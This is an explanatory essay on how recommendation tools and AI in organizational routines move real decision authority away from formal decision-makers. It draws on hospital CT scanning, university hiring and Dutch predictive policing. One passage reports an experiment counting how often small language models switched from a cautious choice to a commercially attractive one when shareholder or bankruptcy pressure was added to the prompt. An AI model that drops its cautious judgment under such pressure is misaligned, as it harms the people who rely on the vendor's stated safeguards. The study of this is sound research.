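# How AI Tools Built into Organizational Routines Can Shift Real Decision Authority

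## Formal authority, real authority and routines

Authority in an organization is the power to decide what the organization does. Contracts, laws, job descriptions and organization charts establish who has the right to decide, but someone else may actually make the decision. For example, a clerk collects the papers for a loan file, an analyst works out the figures and writes "approve" at the bottom, and a manager with four minutes before her next meeting signs it. The analyst has in fact made the decision, although it legally belongs to the manager.

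Software now does some of the analyst's work. A scoring program, a scheduling tool or a language model may supply the recommendation, an output that the manager is formally free to accept or reject. The organization chart can stay the same even if the power to decide moves. Only studying individual workplaces can show whether it has moved, and to whom. The answers also bear on a larger worry about gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions.

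*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Its examples all involve people: shareholders who have little control over their board, a board dominated by top executives, and executives who approve whatever the divisions propose. Each of these is at times only a nominal decision-maker, in whose name a decision is issued whether or not they made it.

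### Aghion and Tirole's model

The model has a manager, who holds the formal right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and recommends one. The projects look alike from outside, and at least one would turn out so badly for each person that neither wants to choose without knowing more. Both can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The manager succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

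If the manager knows the facts, she chooses the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends the project he prefers, and she accepts it as long as their interests are close enough that she expects to do better with his choice than with no project. If neither knows them, no project goes ahead. If E is the probability that the manager knows the facts and e is the probability that the subordinate does, the subordinate effectively makes the decision with probability (1 − E)e, even though he has no formal right to make it.

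Suppose the manager signs 100 files but independently investigates only 10 of them, and the recommender has an answer for 90% of files. She decides the 10 she investigates, and the recommender's answer determines the outcome in 81 of the other 90. The remaining 9 get no informed decision from anyone. In the model that means no project, but in a real office it more likely means whatever the default is.

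How much this costs her is a separate matter. It depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, α, which in the simplest version of the model is the chance that both parties prefer the same project. With α at 0.8, about 65 of the 81 files come out just as the manager would have wanted, and 16 don't. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and g(E) is the cost of her own digging. The middle term is the part she gets by following recommendations. She digs until a little more effort costs more than it brings in, and what it brings in is (1 − αe)B: the value of her favourite project, less what she would have got anyway by going along.

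That expression implies that a manager has less reason to check a recommender who has an answer more often. With α still at 0.8, she stands to gain 0.6B from checking if the recommender has an answer half the time, but only 0.28B if the recommender has one nine times in ten. She can therefore give up most of her real authority without ever being lazy or careless.

Overload also shifts real authority to the recommender, by making it harder for the manager to investigate. Say she has time to investigate ten files a month. When her department handles 20 files, E is 50%: she settles ten and the recommender settles nine. Then the department grows to 100 files. She still investigates ten, as carefully as ever, but E has dropped to 10% and the recommender's share has risen from 45% to 81%. Her title and place on the organization chart haven't changed, and she may well feel that she is working as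 she always did. Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where waiting costs money, a manager with a short deadline makes a cursory check and signs, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't check at all.

Delegation can still be the right choice. In the model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to gather information, so a boss who rarely interferes gets better proposals. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded, because staff put more effort into finding things out when their boss has no time to interfere. A boss with spare time could promise not to interfere, but the promise wouldn't be credible. Aghion and Tirole expect organizations to delegate the formal right to decide where a decision matters little to the boss and a lot to the subordinate, where she can trust him, and where the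 work is new enough that her experience doesn't help. They also distinguish a superior who deliberately stays out of minor matters from one who rubber-stamps proposals because she knows too little.

Part of that argument doesn't apply when software replaces the subordinate, because a program doesn't work harder when its user promises not to overrule it. The remaining benefits are that delegation saves the manager's attention and, where the program is good, produces better answers than the manager would have reached alone. These benefits can justify delegating, and an organization that delegates knowingly gives up only authority it was willing to give up.

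### Routines as people describe them and as they perform them

The model treats a decision as a single event, whereas offices mostly decide through organizational routines, which are repeated patterns of action by several people that get a recurring piece of work done, such as hiring or approving loans. *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) distinguishes two aspects of a routine. The "ostensive" aspect is the routine in principle, which is what people describe when a newcomer asks how hiring works. The "performative" aspect is the routine in practice, which consists of "specific actions, by specific people, in specific places and times". The paper takes both terms from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who had used them to write about power.

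People describe a routine by its steps, and a list of steps usually leaves out who decides the result. "The manager reviews the recommendation and approves it" fairly describes both the department with 20 files and the one with 100. Authority can therefore shift a great deal in practice while the description stays true, and people may not notice because they teach and audit the description. Written records are not much of a safeguard either. In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues recall Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of a filing procedure with seven clearly defined steps. Staff had to improvise to complete it, then used their practical sense to make it look as if they had followed the sequence.

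A student housing department at a large American state university shows the same gap with more at stake. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) tracks how the department hired about 350 students a year to live and work in its residence halls. At first every hall ran its own process, and its building director and staff chose whom they wanted. One hall hired a known party-goer, partly because he would get on with residents whom the rest of the staff couldn't reach. Then a central administrator redesigned the routine to save everyone time. Applicants now attended two classes where staff observed and scored them, and only those above a certain score went on to the halls for interviews.

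The hiring steps had not changed. Applicants were still screened and interviewed, then given an offer or a rejection, and building directors still chose their staff. But the central office now filtered the pool and set rules about what directors could ask and what counted as a valid reason for a hiring decision. The pool became much more uniform. Central administrators were delighted, since they could now train the staff as specialists in problems such as eating disorders. The directors had wanted mixed teams, which were now harder to build, and some started going around the official process. The redesign was open, no software did the screening, and nearly everyone had agreed that the old way was wasteful, but the directors discovered only afterwards how much say over hiring they had lost.

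Feldman could see this because she used ethnography, research by long observation of people at work, usually with interviews and documents. She spent about 1,750 hours in the department over four years, sat in on meetings, followed supervisors and their subordinates, and in the last year collected 10,000 emails. An organization chart would have shown building directors in charge of their student staff both before and after. A questionnaire would probably have produced the ostensive version, the same list of steps both times. She would also have had to choose its questions in advance, and she arrived with the wrong one. She meant to study why routines stay stable, but changed her question when she found that most of the routines she was studying were changing.

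Aghion and Tirole acknowledged that measuring real authority was the hard part. They suggested asking people, looking at who benefits from decisions, noticing whose favor people in the organization seek, or counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, though this count can mislead because people don't propose what they expect to be rejected. An observer on site can do most of these at once, but she can't tell how common the patterns she sees are. Feldman saw her routines mainly from one unit of one department, and nobody can know who would have been hired that year under the old process.

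### Where real authority goes

In the housing department, real authority moved to other people in the same organization. It can also move to those who build or configure a system, who may be absent when it is used. *The Duality of Technology* (Orlikowski, 1992) draws on eight months of research in the late 1980s at Beta Corporation, a multinational software consultancy. The systems there were rule-based programs that one would not now call AI. Beta's consultants had laid out their clients' computer screens by hand until a small group of technical staff wrote a tool that placed every field automatically according to built-in rules. Senior managers wanted this change. One complained that, left to themselves, some consultants would produce Michelangelos and others Jackson Pollocks.

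After that, a consultant typed in the data fields and the tool produced the screen. Consultants could still draw a screen by hand, but they lacked the time and were usually reprimanded for it. So when a client disliked a layout, they said that the tools only worked that way. This was false, but clients who knew little about computers believed it. A survey of those clients would presumably have recorded a technical limitation. An observer had to be present to see that the technical staff had chosen the layout months earlier, and that management, the schedule and the consultants' own convenience now kept it in place. In one respect, Beta's case is the opposite of the housing department's. Beta's consultants had long and routinely ignored the company's official written method, and the tools made practice match it.

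The builder of a commercial language model is normally a different company from the organization that uses it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole to this arrangement and describes three levels of control: the vendor trains the model, the organization writes the standing instructions and designs the workflow, and the user asks the question and judges the answer. The organization and its users can't undo what the vendor did in training. Park argues that a system can acquire real authority when it proposes both the options and how to weigh them, while managers still sign off on the decision.

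Park tested how easily business pressure could override the vendor's choices. The test used four small models from 2024 and 2025 and 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a commercially attractive one. Park then added a short passage about pressure from shareholders, looming bankruptcy or competitors, and counted how often the majority choice over 50 runs switched from the cautious option to the commercial one.

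| Model | Cautious majorities that flipped under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before Meta's instruction and alignment training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 5 of 57 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama rows are the most informative because only the training differs between them. A firm that builds a routine around such a model adopts the vendor's view of acceptable trade-offs before any manager looks at a case, and switching vendors changes that view. Many organizations may welcome the vendor's view. In one dilemma, for example, the answer that did not change was to halt a food line where contamination was rising. Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem, which seems too strong for an experiment that deliberately used short, simple prompts and involved no actual organization.

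Sometimes authority ends up with a system's output. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, labels a system a "manager" when its output becomes the default directive around which people organize their work, whether formal oversight, workplace norms or colleagues' expectations keep it there. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) locates the change in what people do with the output, as they rely on it, contest it, modify it or override it, so installing the system doesn't bring the change about by itself. The builders of a machine-learning system shape its general tendencies but don't assess individual applicants, so if a clerk simply acts on an applicant's score, no human being has formed a view of that applicant. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how users' deference can give a system informal authority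 that nobody granted it. It also warns that providers may keep more influence than they publicly acknowledge, so it is easy to misread who holds authority in such a case.

One can tell these situations apart by asking whose judgment would have changed the outcome had it been different. For the 81 files, it is the recommender's. For a screen at Beta, it is the judgment of the technical staff who wrote the layout rules and of the managers who insisted on them. In the housing department, it is the judgment of both the central scorers, who determined which candidates could be hired, and the directors, who chose among them. If nobody working on the case formed a judgment, and only a different output would have changed the decision, then authority rests with the output.

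In determining who really made a decision, a person's judgment should count only if they had a real chance to form it and act on it. Otherwise the answer is always the person with the formal right to decide, because they could in theory have refused. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), writing about research teams, says the person approving a recommendation must be able to inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and have real power to override the recommendation or escalate it. A manager who reviews a recommendation this way and then agrees with it has made the decision, but one who signs without reading has not, although their signatures look the same.

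## CT scanners in two hospitals

The building directors in Feldman's study lost much of their say because an administrator redesigned the hiring routine. Authority can also shift without a deliberate redesign, when a new machine arrives and some people can work it better than others. *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (Barley, 1986) describes how this happened in two radiology departments that introduced identical CT scanners, which combine X-rays with computing to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Unlike the AI of 2026, these scanners made no recommendations, so people had to decide both how to take the images and what the images meant. Yet over nine months the two departments came to divide those decisions quite differently.

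Radiologists are doctors who read images and make diagnoses, while technologists run the equipment. With ordinary X-rays, the two groups hardly needed to talk. Standard procedures told the technologist what to do (a complete set for an arm, for example, was four images in certain positions), so each group could do its job well without knowing how to do the other's. CT had few standard procedures at first, and whoever ran a scan needed some idea of what the doctor hoped to see in it. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*, retell Barley's study phase by phase and trace much of the trouble to this overlap between the two jobs.

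Barley started observing the departments months before the scanners arrived, as the podcast Talking About Organizations' *Institution and action* points out, so he knew how the departments had worked without them. He stayed for nearly nine months after the scanners went into operation. He shadowed doctors and technologists, sorted their exchanges into recurring types that he called scripts, and calculated the percentage of operating decisions that doctors made. Formal authority was the same at both hospitals and didn't change during the study. Doctors outranked technologists and could choose who ran a scan and whether to be in the room for it.

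### Suburban

The hospital that Barley called Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who had worked with CT before, and transferred in two technologists from elsewhere in radiology who had not. Barley called the first three weeks the negotiation of discretion. The radiologist told the technologists which procedures he preferred, often with his reasons ("preference stating"). They asked him practical questions in advance ("anticipatory questioning") and explained their actions without being asked, and he confirmed that they had acted correctly ("unsought validation"). His reasons sometimes grew into long conversations about disease and how to recognize it in a scan, which didn't happen in other scanning areas. As the technologists proved competent, he gave them more discretion, and by the end of the third week they were starting to solve problems together.

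In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through the unit. The technologists now knew more about CT than most of the doctors they answered to, and some of that knowledge was about reading the images. When a doctor asked an irrelevant question or made a faulty suggestion, correcting the doctor openly would have been an affront, so the technologists slipped in the right information while trying not to appear to teach ("clandestine teaching"). Sometimes a radiologist asked a technologist whether a scan showed disease, and the technologist answered ("role reversal"). Neither side liked this. "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job," one technologist said nervously. Doctors also blamed technologists for problems caused by the equipment.

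The technologists began to think that the radiologists knew less than they should. The radiologists weren't used to being thought inadequate, worried about making a serious mistake and found the computer baffling, and they became hostile. Then they started staying in their office, which spared everyone awkward conversations. But the radiologists now saw only finished scans, and the technologists made the routine decisions about how to produce them. The technologists gained this authority because the radiologists had left, and the radiologists could have returned at any time, so Barley's name for this phase, "usurping autonomy", makes it sound more like a seizure of power than it was.

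The doctors still made the diagnoses, but they gave up control over how the scans were made, and therefore over the images they based those diagnoses on.

### Urban

At the other hospital, Urban, the doctors knew more about CT than the technologists did. Urban recruited a radiologist who knew CT and paired that doctor with a staff radiologist who had kept up with the research on body scanning. The eight technologists it moved into the unit were skilled in other kinds of imaging, but none had used a body scanner.

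These doctors gave orders, usually without reasons ("direction giving"), and then contradicted them ("countermands"). They often took over the machine ("usurping the controls"). The technologists learned to wait and ask what to do next ("direction seeking"), partly because they didn't know and partly because they had decided that the radiologists' orders were unpredictable. The doctors took the constant questions as a sign that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and tightened their control. Barley called this phase "negotiating dependence".

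After four weeks the doctors tried to fix the problem by staying out of the scanning area, so that the technologists would have to make decisions on their own. But the technologists had never found any method in the doctors' instructions, and they kept going to the doctors' office to ask rather than proceed by trial and error. The doctors, more irritated than before, answered with derision, in scripts that Barley labelled "unexpected criticisms" and "accusatory questions". At the end of the sixth week the doctors returned to the scanner and the old pattern resumed. Barley called these two phases "constructing and ensuring ineptitude".

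On day 105, the hospital moved out the four technologists whom the doctors considered least competent, and radiologists new to CT began rotating in, as they had at Suburban. But these newcomers were far more likely to ask technologists for direction ("technical consultation"), and the two groups gave each other instructions as they worked ("mutual execution"). Technologists began to make an appreciable share of the operating decisions, but the doctors stayed in the room and kept guiding the scans. Barley called this last phase "toward independence".

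Doctors left the scanning area at both hospitals, but decisions passed to the technologists only at Suburban. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who doesn't investigate hands over real authority only if the subordinate has an answer. Suburban's technologists had answers because an experienced colleague had spent three weeks explaining his reasons to them. Urban's technologists had received instructions without reasons, so they followed the doctors down the corridor to ask what to do.

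### A model of deciding and learning

Barley suggested that the distribution of expertise might explain the difference, but he didn't work out which kind of expertise mattered or how. Black and colleagues tried to answer both questions with a simulation. Their starting model tracks T, the fraction of CT procedures that the technologists know how to carry out, and D, the corresponding fraction for the doctors.

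The rule for who decides follows from who knows what. Technologists make every decision they know how to make, even when the doctors know how as well. That looks generous of the doctors, as the paper admits, but it matches what Barley saw when the two groups were getting along. Doctors make the decisions that only they know how to make. The two groups divide the procedures that neither knows yet, and the division depends on their relative knowledge:

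R = D / T

N = Rᵃ / (1 + Rᵃ)

Here N is the share of these unfamiliar procedures that the doctors take. The exponent a describes how they like to allocate work. Below 1, they lean toward giving the less skilled group practice, and above 1 they lean toward having the more skilled group do the job. Black and colleagues set it at 2, a mild preference for efficiency, because Urban's doctors so often took the controls. (This is the form of the rule that fits their explanation of it: two groups who know equally much split the unfamiliar work evenly.)

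The shares of all operating decisions are then

technologists' share = T + (1 − N)(1 − D)(1 − T)

doctors' share = D(1 − T) + N(1 − D)(1 − T)

and they add up to 1. The product (1 − D)(1 − T) is the fraction of procedures that neither group knows, on the assumption that their knowledge overlaps only as much as it would by chance.

Black and colleagues start the doctors at 0.5 in both hospitals. They start the technologists at 0.3 in Suburban, where two of the four had experience, and at 0.1 in Urban, where none did. For every 100 operating decisions on the first day, the equations give this:

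| First day, per 100 decisions | Suburban | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Technologists know how, so they decide | 30 | 10 |
| Only doctors know how, so they decide | 35 | 45 |
| Neither knows, doctors decide | 26 | 43 |
| Neither knows, technologists decide | 9 | 2 |
| **Technologists' total** | **39** | **12** |
| **Doctors' total** | **61** | **88** |

The last piece is learning. Each group learns by making decisions that go beyond what it already knows:

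technologists' learning = (technologists' share − T) / τ

doctors' learning = (doctors' share − D) / τ

where τ is the time it takes to pick up operating knowledge. Whatever a group learns today adds to its knowledge tomorrow, which changes the next day's shares. Black and colleagues left out forgetting because the study was short, so a group that decides less than it knows just stops learning.

This loop between deciding and learning makes the two hospitals diverge. On the first day at Suburban, the gap that drives learning is 0.09 for technologists and 0.11 for doctors, so the two groups learn at about the same speed. At Urban it is 0.02 for technologists and 0.38 for doctors, so the doctors learn about 22 times as fast. If one runs the equations forward with no change of staff, Suburban's technologists make more than half of the decisions once they know about 40% of the procedures, when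 the doctors still know about 54%. They can do this while knowing less than the doctors because the doctors leave them whatever they can do. Urban's technologists stay close to 0.1 because they can't learn without deciding, and the doctors won't let them decide until they have learned.

The same equations show why a change of staff could move so many decisions at once. Suppose inexperienced radiologists arrive and the doctors' knowledge falls to 0.1, the figure Black and colleagues use elsewhere for low expertise. With the technologists still at 0.3, their share jumps immediately from 39% to 87%, before anyone has learned anything. At Urban, with both groups at 0.1, the same drop produces an even split.

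Exact percentages like these can make the model look better supported than it is. Black and colleagues inferred the starting values from Barley's descriptions and revised the model until its behavior resembled what he had seen, so the resemblance isn't an independent test. The exercise does establish that a difference in who knew what at the start is enough to produce the divergence. The hospitals needn't have differed in culture or management, though they may have.

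### Staying away to save face

Suburban's doctors were troubled that technologists could see them failing to read the images, because reading images was what made them radiologists. Not knowing how to operate the scanner can't alone explain why they left, since a doctor who can't work a machine might happily let someone else work it.

Black and colleagues therefore added two more quantities, the doctors' diagnostic knowledge and the technologists'. Doctors' knowledge has a minimum level, because medical training gives them some basis for reading any kind of image. There is a maximum for technologists, because at that time experience on the job could not replace medical school and residency. Both groups learn to read CT images only when a doctor takes part in the scanning, because doctors then see how the images are produced and technologists hear what doctors are looking for.

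The "threat of role reversal" is the fraction of diagnostic knowledge that technologists have and doctors lack. As it rises, doctors take part less. Black and colleagues made this relationship steep, so a few embarrassing moments keep doctors away much of the time. In their simulation of Suburban, a threat of 5% or less is enough to drive the doctors out, so the technologists needed to know only a little about disease that the doctors didn't.

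Once the doctors stay away, they stop learning to read CT images, so the technologists keep their small advantage and the doctors still have a reason to stay away. The technologists now control how the scans are made, but they learn diagnosis more slowly and have much less chance to learn what makes a scan useful, because a doctor is no longer in the room to explain what it is for.

Suburban's radiologists avoided the scanner because being there exposed what they didn't know, not because they were overloaded. More time would have helped the manager with 100 files, but it would not have helped them. Counting doctors' hours or caseloads would not have revealed the cause.

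The extended model also explains why the new radiologists at Urban behaved so differently from those at Suburban. Urban's first doctors had kept the machine to themselves for 15 weeks and explained little, so the technologists had learned little about diagnosis. The new radiologists could ask them how to run a scan without much risk that the answer would reveal a better reading of it than their own, so they stayed in the room and learned quickly. It is uncomfortable that this cooperation was possible because the first doctors had behaved badly, and that good teaching at Suburban led to the later embarrassment there.

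Black and colleagues then varied the starting knowledge of both groups and measured what each imaginary department knew after nine months. Their measure combines the doctors' diagnostic knowledge with the technologists' operating knowledge, as a percentage of the most that the two groups could know:

| Doctors' starting CT expertise | Technologists start low | Technologists start medium | Technologists start high |
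|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 55% | 75% |
| Medium | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| High | 55% | 81% | 96% |

Two groups of beginners end up at 99%, while beginners paired with experts end up at 55% or 75%. Black and colleagues conclude that when a technology is new, the balance between the groups matters more than how much either of them knows. *Collaborating across boundaries* (Black, 2002), a dissertation containing an earlier version of the analysis, recommends using staffing and training to even out expertise. The measure tilts the result somewhat because it counts skill at running the scanner only when technologists have it, not when doctors do. This is partly why a department like early Urban scores badly. One could defend that choice because running the scanner is the technologists' job, but it assumes an answer to the question of who ought to decide.

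### Three patterns instead of one scale

Barley had summed up the difference between the hospitals as a matter of centralization. Urban was more centralized, because doctors kept more of the operating decisions, and Suburban was more decentralized. Black and colleagues think a single scale hides too much, and they distinguish three patterns:

- Collaboration, in Suburban's first phase and Urban's last. Both groups take part in scanning, and both learn.
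- Professional dominance, in Urban's first three phases. Doctors decide and learn, and technologists do neither.
- Occupational separation, in Suburban's second phase. Technologists run the scanner alone, doctors read the finished images, and neither group learns much from the other.

They seem to be right about this. By Barley's percentages, Suburban's second phase looks like a continuation of its first, with technologists making a growing share of decisions. But in the first phase, an informed doctor chose to give them discretion, was there to see how they used it, and could have taken a decision back and made it well. In the second phase, doctors who didn't understand the scanner kept away from it. Doctors still had the right to take decisions back, but most no longer had the knowledge to use it. Counting who makes each decision doesn't distinguish the two phases, so an organization that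 wants to know whether it has delegated a decision or lost it would also have to check whether the people in charge could still make it.

In none of the three patterns do technologists dominate doctors. Doctors could push technologists aside when they knew more and leave when they knew less, an option the technologists did not have. Barley himself later criticized research of this kind. In *What's Under Construction Here?*, Leonardi and Barley (2010) argue that scholars had been so keen to refute the idea that technology determines how people organize that they played down both power and the physical properties of the technology. Both mattered in these hospitals. CT tied taking images to reading them, which X-ray had kept separate, and the doctors' rank then determined what each group could do about it.

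In the model, that rank is fixed. Black and colleagues don't think it is fixed in reality, since the doctors' authority came from years of training, credentials and custom, but it changes far more slowly than control of the scanner. Real authority over scanning moved within weeks. Nine months of observation can't show whether formal authority would eventually have followed, for example through a rule that technologists choose the scanning procedure.

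The model also leaves out things that Barley's material didn't cover. It treats all doctors as equally skilled, and all technologists as equally skilled, so it can't show experienced technologists teaching inexperienced ones, which may well have happened at Suburban. It omits courses and conferences, where doctors could have learned to read CT images without facing a technologist, on the grounds that these work too slowly to matter within nine months. It also assumes that whatever doctors learn about diagnosis is correct. Barley didn't record the quality of the diagnoses, so nobody knows whether patients did better under one arrangement or another. His material covers only two hospitals, each with two occupations, one clearly ranked above the other. Black and colleagues say their theory doesn't address workplaces where ranks are closer or more groups are involved.

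### When a tool supplies the judgment

In these hospitals, authority shifted between people because of what they knew. The same equations can also be applied to a case where a tool replaces the technologists and supplies the judgment itself. Neither Barley nor Black and colleagues studied this case, so the result is an inference from their assumptions.

The human half of the learning loop applies most directly to AI tools. Suppose a hospital introduces a tool that can already handle 90% of the procedures, while the doctors know 50% and leave to the tool whatever it can do, as they did with competent technologists. The doctors then make about six decisions in 100. Since they already know how to make 50, they learn nothing new. A newly qualified doctor who knows 10% makes about one decision in 100 and stays at 10%. The model overstates how permanent this would be, because people also learn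 from courses and from watching, and a hospital can reserve some cases for doctors to decide. It also leaves out forgetting, so it understates how much skill doctors could lose by no longer making these decisions.

The technologists' half of the loop does not carry over to AI tools, because the technologists learned from their work. Urban's doctors stayed in control for 15 weeks by keeping the technologists away from the decisions that would have taught them. Doctors can't hold back a tool this way if its vendor trains it elsewhere. Even if they made every decision themselves for a year, an update could raise the share of procedures the tool can handle from 10% to 90% overnight, so their control would no longer sustain itself as it did at Urban.

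The effect on the fear of exposure is harder to predict. Suburban's radiologists were avoiding colleagues who had come to think less of them. A program forms no opinion of its user, and a doctor can consult it in private, so the wish to save face might push doctors to ask the tool instead of colleagues. But if other people can see the doctor's reading next to the tool's, the doctor again risks embarrassment and has a reason to avoid giving an independent reading at all. The model can't predict which is more likely without a new assumption about who can see the doctor's work.

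The other difference is how far the shift could go. Black and colleagues assumed a limit on how much technologists could learn about diagnosis, and that limit helped keep diagnosis with the doctors even when technologists ran the scanner alone. They did not need to consider a machine that also reads the images. The limit for such a tool would depend on how good it is, and the doctors' authority over technologists had rested on being the ones who could make the diagnosis.

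## Crime prediction in the Dutch police

Barley's technologists gained control of scanning because they understood the scanner, whereas a group of back-office staff in the Dutch police gained influence over patrols by interpreting a system they did not understand. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a study that followed the police staff for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. Waardenburg's dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), gives the fullest account.

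The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) predicted where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were likely. Intelligence officers passed its predictions to police managers. Waardenburg observed these officers for 565 hours at a station in a large Dutch city, where she sat beside them, helped with their database searches and joined 47 management meetings. She also held 33 formal interviews with 13 managers, eight intelligence officers, seven data scientists and five patrol officers. The station was already using CAS when she arrived, so she relied on interviews and documents to learn about the period before CAS.

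### How the system worked

The police had their own data scientists build CAS, partly to avoid sharing sensitive data with an outside company. The data scientists divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and compiled three years of history for each square in 76 fortnightly snapshots. Each snapshot held 47 predictive variables. Of these, 19 described the population, such as the average house price or the number of one-parent households, and 28 described crime, such as the time since the last burglary. Each snapshot also recorded whether a crime of the type in question had happened within a two-week window.

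A logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, then learned how the variables went together with crime. It gives each square a score s and turns the score into a probability p:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The x's are the square's values on the 47 variables. The b's are weights, which the training procedure sets so that the probabilities fit past data as closely as possible. In an invented example, a square with a score of −5 has a 0.7% chance of a burglary. If a series of recent break-ins adds 2 to the score, the chance rises to 4.7%.

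Every week CAS repeated the calculation and drew a map. Squares above a certain probability were colored, with darker colors for higher risk. Users could also pick a crime type and a four-hour block of the week. CAS was a simple predictive system even for its time, and Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, did not count it as AI.

### Managers, developers and the people between them

Police managers decided where to send patrols and specialized teams, but they never really looked at the map. They saw their work as practical and the system as complicated and foreign. "You lost me at http," one manager told an intelligence officer. The managers trusted the intelligence officers to deal with the system.

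The data scientists worked in another building, far from daily police work, and this didn't bother them. They thought machine learning produced a different kind of knowledge, one they could and should generate away from the police. They met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to managers. The lead developer, given the pseudonym Dennis in an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), described police officers as people selected for being "very eager to act and not very eager to think".

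The job of connecting the two groups went to staff who had until then looked up information in police databases for others. Their department had so little status that one of them called it a "shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses". In 2013 they got a new title, intelligence officer, and a job description that included interpreting data. After a trial in 2015, evaluators from the police academy proposed that the intelligence officers update each prediction with local news, add detail and explain why CAS had made it. One data scientist thought they could do this without knowing anything about the model, since "they just get the maps".

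### Messenger, interpreter, curator

Waardenburg divides what followed into three roles. As messengers, the intelligence officers simply passed on what CAS produced. For each of four crime types, an officer went through the week's 42 four-hour blocks, making 168 selections in a drop-down menu, and typed every prediction into a Word document. A typical week produced about 28 timeframes and 56 locations. At one management meeting, an intelligence officer called Eva admitted that she had struggled to interpret the predictions and had decided to "take CAS at face value" and present the full list. She and her colleagues were afraid of leaving out a prediction that might come true, and they assumed that managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers did not know, and they found the lists too long and vague to use.

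The intelligence officers concluded that they needed to understand both the model and police work. They asked the data scientists which variables had produced each prediction, because the police response could depend on the answer. If a square was red because of recent burglaries, it might help to send a patrol car, but if it was red because wealthy people lived there, it might be better to warn residents to improve their locks. Wendy, another intelligence officer, said that even knowing the top three variables would help. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables, which didn't show which ones mattered for a given square, and maintained that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning.

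CAS was therefore opaque to the intelligence officers, who used its output but couldn't tell how it was produced. Waardenburg calls the boundary between them and the model impassable, which seems too strong for a logistic regression. For each square, the developers could have multiplied each variable's weight by the square's difference from the average on that variable, and listed the three largest results. This list would have answered Wendy's question, though it would not have revealed the causes of crime, and it would have divided the credit somewhat arbitrarily between overlapping variables, such as the number of recent burglaries and the time since the last one. Much of the opacity seems to have come from the distance between two departments, which an organization can change.

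The intelligence officers did work some things out from police records. They noticed, for example, that CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who come home at 18:00 to a broken window usually report that the burglary happened between 08:00 and 18:00, and the officers reasoned that the data scientists had used only the starting time. When the officers suggested a different calculation, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

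The intelligence officers had more success in learning about police work. They printed out predictions, sat down with patrol officers and asked what was going on in the area. Managers told them to "give us as little as possible", so they cut the weekly list to five timeframes and two locations. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details such as outdated locks or the names of possible suspects. Interpreting the predictions in this way gave them a lot of choice. On November 13, 2017, an intelligence officer called Louisa was deciding which burglary hotspots to recommend. CAS had produced two that came up regularly and two that had never come up before. She asked her colleague Ben, and they had patrol officers sent to the new ones because they guessed the officers would get bored if the hotspots stayed the same.

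Adding suspects also changed the nature of the advice. The police had kept data on individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, but managers found the predictions more useful with a suspect attached, so the intelligence officers added suspects by hand.

In the third role, as curators, they replaced the predictions with their own judgments. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel tool to label police reports and look for patterns. It used the whole period in which a burglary could have happened, not just the start of that period. The tool described past crime and made no predictions, but they could check how it reached its results. Wendy explained that they now identified a problem first, then looked at CAS and found that it supported their judgment.

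The intelligence officers didn't tell police managers about these choices. "We should keep these choices away from police management," the head of intelligence said at a department meeting, reasoning that managers only needed a clear recommendation. The officers presented a single slide with a short piece of advice and no source. One such slide recommended alcohol and drug tests for drivers on weekend nights at certain locations. Near the end of her fieldwork, Waardenburg attended gatherings of intelligence officers from other stations, who also stressed the need to replace predictions.

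### Who decided where patrols went

Managers kept the formal right to deploy officers and could have rejected any slide. According to the intelligence officers, managers usually followed the slides' recommendations, as Aghion and Tirole would expect of superiors who don't investigate.

Influence over deployment went to the people who interpreted the algorithm's output rather than to the algorithm, as shown by what would have changed the advice. When Eva copied out the full list, only a different map would have changed the advice. When Louisa and Ben chose between hotspots, a different choice would also have changed it. Once the intelligence officers worked from their own tool, a different map would probably have made little difference, but a different opinion from Wendy could have sent a team to another neighborhood.

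Some of this influence had belonged to officers further down the hierarchy, who were responsible for particular neighborhoods and wrote the to-do lists that guided the week's police work. According to Waardenburg and colleagues, these lists came to look messy and idiosyncratic beside data-based ones, so managers took over writing them and made intelligence officers their main source. Patrol officers still had to respond to unpredicted accidents and emergencies, so the intelligence officers influenced only the work that managers could plan.

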